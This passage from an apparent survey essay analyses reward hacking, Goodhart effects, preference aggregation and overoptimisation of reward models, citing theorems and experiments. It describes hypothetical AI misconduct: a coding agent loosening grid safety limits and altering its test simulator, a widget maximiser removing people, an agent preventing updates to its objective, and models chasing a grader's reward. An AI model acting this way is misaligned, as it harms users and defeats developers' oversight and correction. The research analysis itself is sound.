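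Different language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% for a single model asked twice. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement between the two methods to 78%, but improved the accuracy of the language model's predictions by only about one percentage point. Much of the decision evidently depends on which model applies the list of principles.

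*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) adds a check on the criteria a model writes to explain a choice. A verifier tests whether the criteria alone are enough to predict that choice, and the software revises or discards criteria that fail. This removes explanations that don't fit the choice, but criteria can still predict it for the wrong reason.

### What happens when many people share one score

Most reward models pool labels from many people. Suppose that 60% of labellers rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The win rates are:

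| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rates, with C's score set to 0, gives A a score of about 1.24 and B a score of about 1.55. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds generally. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its real average win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their real average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

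The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Chatbot training doesn't fit these assumptions neatly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes as developers collect data.

B could be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, but the votes don't contain enough information to decide. Suppose the majority values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 3 and 2. B then has a higher average value than A, 2.4 to 1.8. If the majority's values are instead 10, 1 and 0, A has the higher average, 6 to 1.8, but every vote stays the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these.

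The result also depends on C, which hardly anyone wants. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. A company can therefore change which answer wins by changing which bad answers it includes. Labellers can also change the result by lying. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. In their main illustration, a chatbot helps students with college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that reading about the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average effect is +3.2 points, but users vote 80%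 to 20% against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Hidden context can affect one person's data too. The booking assistant would have this problem if it pooled holidays with business trips that an employer paid for.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts that answer a beats answer b with probability

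Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread is a sign that people, or the instructions they followed, disagree about the answer. Unlike the uncertainty in Bayesian IRL, this spread doesn't shrink towards zero as more data comes in, because it represents disagreement.

They tested the method on a dataset where half the labels were for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without giving the software this information. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a "jailbreak" prompt (one written to get round a chatbot's safety training) above a safe answer. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time. A version that learned distributions and scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the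 bottom 1% rule, the distributional version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32%.

The cautious rule does not solve every case. In the grant example, if leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone, mentioning it has a worst case of −1, so the rule still leaves it out. A developer could at least see from the spread that people disagree about the grant, and Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend examining such cases by hand.

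### The case against storing preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences, which all the forms so far try to capture, are the wrong target because people construct them from their values and reasons. On their account, a person first judges the options by separate standards, such as whether a job is interesting and whether it is secure. The person then weighs these judgements against each other, as far as they can, and decides. A stored preference records only the result, so if circumstances change, software that lacks the reasons can't determine whether the preference still holds.

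They object to using a reward function for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over a long period, but not to using one in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel. In those settings, people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a reward function can represent this well enough.

Giving the assistant a separate reward function for each task doesn't solve the problem if the assistant adds up its rewards across tasks. It could then get more reward by steering the user towards tasks that are easy to score well on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks outcomes within each task but has no preference between outcomes in different tasks. They admit it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

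For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. If a person is choosing between two very different careers, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It may put the person's values ahead of an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. They point out that labellers already apply something like this standard when they judge which answer is more truthful or less harmful, rather than which one they would personally enjoy.

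This seems a better description of what labellers do, and it explains why a system shouldn't treat their labels as the user's own wants. But pooling is still a problem, because people disagree about what a good assistant would do. If developers train a single score on their judgements, the Borda result applies again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to negotiate the standards.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a related proposal, "thick models of value". Like Sen, they object that choices don't show people's motives, so a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. They also object to plain text, because a sentence in a prompt can as easily be a slogan as a value. A thick model would limit what counts as a value, include shared norms, and record how values support one another, such as when someone values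 health in order to be there for their children. An assistant with such a model might learn that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life.

The diagnosis is convincing, but Edelman and colleagues describe the remedy, thick models, as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Someone also has to decide what counts as a value, and a mistake could lead software to treat something a person really wants as a mere impulse.

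### Whether a system that acts can avoid trade-offs

A common reply to these critics is that any system that acts has to choose, and therefore make trade-offs, whatever form its information takes. Gumbo supports this reply because it stores sentences but still calculates benefits and drawbacks before it interrupts anyone. The extracted principles support it too, because they don't determine an answer until something settles the conflicts between them.

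The reply doesn't show that the system needs a complete ranking of options. According to an old argument, an agent without one can be exploited. Suppose it has a job offer in Paris and swaps it for one in Lagos that it can't compare. It then swaps the Lagos offer for the Paris job at $100 less pay, which it also can't compare with Lagos. It has lost $100 for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's answer that the agent can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. That rule blocks the last swap without requiring the agent to decide whether Paris is better than Lagos.

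The system can also hand a hard choice back to the user. Zhou and colleagues count asking, refusing and waiting as actions. The system still has to weigh the user's time against the risk of a mistake, but deciding whether a question is worth 30 seconds of someone's time is much easier than deciding how much political freedom is worth in dollars.

The reply also concerns the moment of action, but a system can store more than it uses in any one decision. Suppose the calendar assistant gains access to its user's bank account. A score fitted to meeting times contains nothing about savings, whereas a written note that the user is saving for a wedding would help the assistant choose a train ticket, even if it wrote the note before it could buy anything. Written forms are therefore a promising way to keep an objective from becoming narrow in content, provided the observations included the wedding.

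The reply therefore shows that trade-offs can't be avoided, but it doesn't weaken the case for storing reasons. Two weights are probably enough for the booking assistant as long as it only handles flights like those in the record. A system that advises someone on work, money and family needs to store the reasons as well.

Keeping only the reasons makes the trade-offs harder to inspect. Anyone can read from the booking assistant's weights that an hour of travel counts as much as $50. If the assistant instead has a page of notes about the traveller, a language model must weigh time against money again for each booking, and a different model may weigh them differently. Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a list of principles together with the model that applies it. Developers should do the same with notes about a person, and test them again whenever they change the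 model.

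## What a narrow objective does when it is maximised

An objective fitted to people's choices will usually leave something out, as the booking assistant's objective left out overnight flights. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) predicts that if a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

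Stuart Armstrong objected that the prediction needs further conditions. In his example, an AI can build 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 by innovative ones, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. An AI that maximises widgets takes over the world if it can, but one that only has to build 15 can use the efficient method and leave everything else alone.

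Armstrong then weakened this reassurance. Suppose the AI's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and accidents make v vary. The expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Efficient production gets the average right, so the AI can improve its score only by reducing the variance of v. If the standard deviation is 2, the expected score is −4. By building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers and removing people who might get in the way, the AI might cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and raise the expected score to −0.01. The gain is small, but the AI has no reason to forgo it because its objective includes nothing else.

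### When every omission is costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and keeps raising it as far as possible.

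For example, take four goods whose amounts can add up to at most 100. The person's value is the sum of ln(1 + x) over the four, where x is the amount of each good, so extra units matter less the more there are. The world starts with 15 of each, which leaves 40 units unused. The robot's objective covers only the first two goods. Suppose it uses up the slack before it takes anything from the others:

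| Stage | Amounts | Robot's score | Person's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 5.55 | 11.09 |
| Slack used up | 35, 35, 15, 15 | 7.17 | 12.71 |
| Maximum | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 7.86 | 7.86 |

In the last stage, the robot gains 0.70 points and the person loses 4.85. The person's value returns to its starting level when the omitted goods have fallen to about 4.5 each. Anyone who judged the objective by the first stage would think it was working well.

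Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its own score. This isn't always bad for the person. If they valued each good at x, the total would rise from 60 to 100 and stay there, however the robot divided the goods.

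The second theorem assumes, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows (with some technical conditions). Under this assumption, maximising any proxy that omits even one attribute can leave the person below any given level of value, provided the floor on an omitted attribute is low enough. In the four-goods example the floor is 0, so value stops falling at 7.86. If the omitted goods could fall to −0.99 each, the final value would be about −1.3.

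I would first question the assumption that everything a person values draws on the same resources. It is wrong for many small systems. A program that sorts someone's photographs, for example, doesn't use up anything their friendships depend on. The assumption is more plausible for a system that controls money, land or people's attention, which affect almost everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a social media feed, where advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being compete for limited space and attention. In their simulation, optimising any two of the four eventually leaves the total worse than at the start.

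They also show that the person can do better by changing the objective along the way. When the two included goods are at 35 and the two omitted ones are at 15, another unit of an omitted good is worth about 0.06 and another unit of an included one about 0.03. If the person switches the robot to the omitted goods and stops it when all four reach 25, their value is 13.03, the highest possible. The third theorem generalises the first step. Near the current state, a proxy made of the attributes that matter most per unit of resources improves things, as long as the robot doesn't waste anything. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, switching it off immediately is the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss.

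### Why a proxy that cannot be hacked is rare

A designer might hope to find a partial objective that is safe to optimise by any method. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two functions. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

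Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would like twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner likes better.

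This stops being true if the robot can act at random. Suppose plan A is to clean only the attic, while plan B has a 90% chance of cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen and a 10% chance of cleaning nothing. On average, A scores 1 point on the proxy and B scores 0.9, but the owner gets 1 point from A and 1.8 from B. Switching from B to A raises the proxy score and reduces the owner's benefit by almost half.

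Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the robot can use any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. The robot can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction, so unless every adjustment moves the two rewards in the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy. But if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, a partial but unhackable proxy always exists, as with the three rooms.

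Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. But they call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", because it counts tiny losses and policies that training would never find. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so.

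*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a test closer to what a designer would worry about. A proxy fails the test if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but maximising it leads to worse results than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The four-goods objective does badly even by this standard if we use the starting state as the reference, because the person's value falls from 11.09 to 7.86.

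### Why the true value rises before it falls

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the measure often works for a while before it fails.

A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies then fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to the direction that raises that reward fastest. Training on a proxy roughly follows the proxy's direction, which at first also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and has to continue along it, in a new direction that may lower the true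 reward.

Suppose a robot has ten hours a day to divide between the kitchen, the garden and standing idle. The proxy gives 2 points per hour in the kitchen and 1 per hour in the garden, but the owner's true values are the other way round. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to turn idle hours into kitchen hours:

| Stage | Kitchen | Garden | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
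| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No idle time left | 8 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 12 |
| Maximum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

When the idle time runs out, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking hours from the garden, which lowers the true reward. If the owner valued an hour in the kitchen even slightly more than one in the garden, this last step would still raise the true reward. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely the true reward is to fall. The risk grows as training continues, because each new face turns the path further from the proxy's original direction.

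Karwowski and colleagues tested randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often the same thing happens with reward models. They also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward falls, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards and can sacrifice a lot of reward.

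A learned score can have another fault, which is that it partly rewards something irrelevant. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example where a chatbot has three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | Starting probability | Chance of being acceptable | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
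| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward for an answer is 0.6 times the chance that it is acceptable plus 0.4 times the irrelevant feature. The reward looks like a good guide because its correlation with acceptability is 0.88 across the chatbot's initial answers. On average, 74.3% of those answers are acceptable.

Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. At λ = 0.035, the chatbot mostly gives answer A, and the acceptance rate rises to about 86%. At λ = 0.005, the acceptance rate falls to about 55%. As λ approaches zero, the chatbot always gives answer C, which is acceptable only 40% of the time.

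Answer C was too rare at the start to spoil the correlation, so a check on typical answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. Gans also proves that if the reward exactly equals acceptability, this kind of training never lowers average acceptability, however strong it is. The harm in the example therefore comes from the irrelevant feature and appears when optimisation is strong.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems about when optimising a proxy score selects mostly for error. The proxy score equals the true value plus an error. If extremely large true values are more common than extremely large errors, the top-scoring options are usually good, and more optimisation keeps helping. If extremely large errors are more common, the top-scoring options owe their scores mostly to error, and further optimisation may achieve nothing or do harm.

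Maier and colleagues argue that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that errors can grow along the many dimensions a proxy leaves unconstrained, and that nobody can measure in advance how large the errors will get. The first point is somewhat persuasive. The second is a good reason for caution, but not knowing the size of the errors isn't evidence that they are large.

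### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

A narrow objective can leave people with less of what they want without causing a catastrophe, and most known cases of reward hacking have been fairly harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when the result would be catastrophic. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how they came about. Rewarding an AI for curing cancer is consequentialist, while rewarding it for copying a doctor's actions is not, and only the first could produce a cure that no doctor knows how to find.

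In the model, the designer's true reward function gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy for this function. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from any policy chosen without information about the environment or what the designer wants. An untrained humanoid robot that moves its joints at random follows such a policy. It falls over and lies there, and the world stays much as it was. The "primordial value" is the best expected true reward from maximising a goal chosen without that information. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would have such a goal, and would use all its abilities to rearrange the world in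 pursuit of it. They consider situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

Random behaviour is therefore safe in their model because it takes skill to produce an extreme outcome. Their example is a coding agent at an electricity company. An agent that edited code at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable agent with the goal of reducing outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modify the simulator that tests its code. The designer could rule out both tricks after thinking of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

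The main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward. Marklund and colleagues measure this in bits, as mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the designer sends a message of k bits, the proxy can contain at most k bits about what the designer wants. To keep the expected result at or above the threshold T,

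bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ v).

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, and v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward from maximising an uninformed goal. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability v. If T = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

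A simplified version shows where the two factors come from. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and 1% of the outcomes in each group are safe. The designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the proxy needs a good top choice in every group. Making a group's top choice safe half the time takes about 2.3 bits, so covering all the groups takes about 2.3 million bits. The agent will never use most of this information, because it applies to groups that turn out to be unattainable.

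Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can do better than random behaviour. They limit the agent by penalising its KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, much as RLHF limits how far a chatbot moves from its starting model. For any limit above zero bits, there is a proxy with no more than that much information that beats the contemporary value at some level of optimisation. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others.

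They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Even a little information helps an agent pick better policies from a harmless set, and a limited agent stays close enough to that set to avoid the strange outcomes where the proxy is badly wrong. Similarly, the acceptance rate of Gans's chatbot peaks at a moderate λ. But the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny, and a designer would still have to find the right proxy and the right limit.

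### How much depends on the assumptions

The 2.3 million bits in the example would fit in about 290 kilobytes. A comparison label provides at most one bit, so collecting them would take at least 2.3 million labels, which a large company could gather. But the theorem gives only a minimum, so a proxy with that many bits could still be unsafe.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, in the millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes. For D to reach even one terabyte with T = 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Such a small v is less absurd than it sounds, because they treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the coding agent will observe, and nearly all possible records of that length are noise.

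But a designer doesn't have to rule out noise one record at a time. The theorem assumes that each outcome's true reward is independent of the others', so learning that one blackout is bad provides no evidence about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to known categories of outcomes, where all outcomes in a category have the same reward and p is the chance of reaching a category. They argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable.

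I don't find this convincing for broad categories. "The grid works normally" covers a vast number of futures, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them, even though it couldn't bring about any particular one. With p close to 1, the minimum in the example drops to two or three bits. The designer still has to define "works normally" in a way that an agent can't satisfy by modifying the simulator. That may be very hard, but this formula doesn't measure how hard.

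The assumption that typical outcomes are nearly worthless depends on how much the agent can affect. It is plausible for a superintelligent robot that can rearrange the world. But a route planner that maximised random scores would suggest absurd detours, and drivers would ignore them. Its advice would be about as useless as random advice, so the two baselines would not differ much. The assumption becomes more realistic as a system gains new kinds of action.

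The fixed objective probably matters most. In the simplified version, the designer must prepare for a million groups because they choose the proxy before anyone knows which group is attainable. If they could wait until the agent found out, they would need about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Real agents often discover their options gradually and can ask people about them as they come up. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a possible remedy, but leave open when it would avert catastrophe. Continual updating also requires an agent that accepts updates, and an agent that maximises its current proxy may score higher on that proxy by preventing them.

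Their theorems also don't cover the usual way of building AI systems, in which a company stops training early and deploys a model with frozen parameters. Such a model may or may not act as though it were maximising something. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its training objective, because networks are limited, data is finite and training is imperfect. This makes the perfect maximiser in the theorems less realistic, but a model's departures from its objective can also be harmful.

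### Learned objectives and the paperclip maximiser

The standard example of maximising a single objective is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. Its designers wrote that goal by hand, but the theorems also apply to a goal learned from people's choices. This is because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only which attributes a proxy leaves out, and Marklund and colleagues consider only how much information the proxy contains.

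Learning can still help by making the objective less narrow in content. The four-goods example shows how much:

| Goods in the objective | Value at the start | Value when the slack runs out | Value at the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.09 | 12.34 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 11.09 | 12.71 | 7.86 |
| 3 | 11.09 | 12.91 | 10.61 |
| 4 | 11.09 | 13.03 | 13.03 |

A robot that maximises an objective with only one good is a small-scale paperclip maximiser. Adding goods to the objective greatly reduces the damage, but even with three of the four included, the person ends up slightly worse off than if the robot had done nothing. The loss would be much larger if the minimum level of the fourth good were lower.

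A learned objective can also be wrong about the things it is supposed to measure, whereas a paperclip counter at least counts paperclips accurately. The error may arise as it did with Gans's answer C, or because the software relied on a mistaken model of how people choose.

The main advantage of a learned objective is that the software can treat it as an estimate. Observing more choices can correct the estimate, and a method such as Bayesian IRL can represent how uncertain it is. A designer who fixes the estimate and gives it to a powerful maximiser loses this advantage, and the outcome is then likely to resemble the paperclip maximiser's, though perhaps in a less extreme form. The comparison is much weaker if the designer keeps the objective open to correction.

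### When a partial objective is harmless

Leaving something out of the objective does no harm if the system can't affect it, or if designers can make the system hold it constant. In the four-goods example, a robot that had to leave the last two goods at 15 would stop at 12.71, and every increase in its score would benefit the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that holding the omitted attributes constant works in general, provided the proxy assigns the correct value to the attributes it includes. The practical difficulty is making a system preserve things that nobody has listed.

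An omission can also be harmless because the omitted thing improves along with the score. If a language app maximises how many words its users remember, its objective leaves out their enjoyment, but people often enjoy making progress. This could stop being true if learning the last few words required hours of drilling.

A short list of options helps too. If a calendar assistant can only choose between five meeting times, its designer can check whether the top-scoring time is ever much worse for the user than the others. The designer can't do this for an agent that can write and run any program.

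Wider use can make a partial objective harmful, just as new abilities can. For example, the road scores in Google Maps barely reflect how much residents value a quiet street. This hardly matters if only a few drivers follow its routes, but if most of a town's drivers do, the same scores could send steady traffic past people's homes.

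## Measuring how far a learned objective can be pushed, and limiting it

The theorems about incomplete objectives imply that optimising a proxy hard enough will often leave people worse off, but they don't establish how soon this happens with a real reward model. Developers need to know when to stop, because training a chatbot on its reward model for too long makes it worse, while stopping too early wastes labels that people gave. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true value falls.

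### A reward model that stands in for people

The obvious way to find the stage at which training stops improving the answers is to keep asking people to compare new answers with old ones. Estimating how often they prefer the new ones, to within two percentage points, takes about 2,400 comparisons, and a developer would need a fresh set at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large reward model:

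1. Treat the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth.
2. Use them to label pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
4. Optimise a chatbot against the proxy and track its gold score.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues optimised the chatbot, a version of GPT-3, in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

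They measured how far the chatbot had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, counted from its starting level:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of gain and β determines how quickly that rate falls. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain is 0.67 points for the best of 10 answers, 0.80 for the best of about 150, and 0.53 for the best of 60,000. The gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is e², or about 7.4.

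Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran an experiment up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise any faster, which is mildly reassuring.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. If gold scores follow a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher proxy scores still have higher gold scores on average. When the noise varies as much as the gold scores do, the gold score rises by an average of half a point for each extra proxy point. The proxies must therefore have made some other kind of error, such as overrating answers that were rare in the training data.

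Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation when GPT-4's judgements of which answer is better replace the gold score. These methods tend to produce longer answers, but correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

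### How much optimisation the data can support

A divergence budget caps how far a trained policy may move from its starting policy, measured as KL divergence. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons can't work out from their results what budget to set. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for this effect.

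Their model has a huge pool of possible answers. The true rewards of the answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the pool relevant. If the developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms come from separate arguments. A policy that chooses without any information about rewards gets an average answer, and moving K nats away from it can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal variables grows only as the square root of the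 logarithm of their number.

With p = 0.01 and a budget large enough not to matter, the cap is:

| Comparisons | Cap on the gain | Budget beyond which the cap stops rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |

A hundred times as much data raises the cap from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations, an increase of less than 60%. A developer with 1,000 comparisons who raises the budget from 3 nats to 7 gains almost nothing in this model, and in practice gives the chatbot more room to exploit the proxy's errors. With a budget of 2 nats, the cap is 2 standard deviations in every row of the table, so collecting more labels doesn't raise it.

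A real policy may fall well short of these caps. To show that the cap has roughly the right shape, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a small set of answers, which reveals their full ranking. With 100,000 comparisons, the set contains 447 answers, only four or five of which are relevant to any one prompt. Picking the best of those gains about 1σ, compared with a cap of 3.9σ, and the gap shrinks to a factor of √2 only with far more data. Spreading the comparisons over more answers would probably do better, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

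The experiments are more encouraging. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of answers labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the best gold score it could reach by picking among as many as 8,192 answers to a prompt. When the labels were free of noise, a curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √M explained 80% and a straight line in M explained 57%. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, the √(log M) curve explained around 95%.

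Returns clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fits about as well as one in √(log M), and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The extra comparisons also came from new prompts, 300 from each, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. Finding the peak meant checking the gold score at every level of optimisation, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

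### What a gold model leaves out

Because these experiments measure a proxy against the gold model, they can't measure how far the gold model itself departs from human preferences. If the gold model gives high scores to confident but false answers, a proxy that learns to do the same will appear accurate.

A gold model is also far more consistent than people. It gives every answer one score, whereas people disagree with each other and overlook some differences more than others. Aouad and colleagues added errors to the labels, but only the random ones that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If labellers keep missing a dangerous dose in fluent medical advice, more labels would not average out the error.

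Unlike users, neither reward model in the experiment is affected by the results. If neither score depends on the user's privacy, the gold score can rise no matter how much privacy is lost. True value to people could therefore peak earlier than the gold curve suggests. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and with chatbots that are trained rather than filtered.

### Whether trained models side with their grader

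A fall in the gold score shows that optimisation has exploited a proxy, but not what the trained model is aiming at. A chatbot might have picked up bad habits that happen to score well, or it might act on its beliefs about what its grader will reward. (A grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, including a reward model.) These two kinds of chatbot could behave differently when the grader changes or is absent.

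In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models that follow their grader from models that follow their developer's intentions. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model usually behave identically, because the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the grader's rewards in conflict with the developer's intentions.

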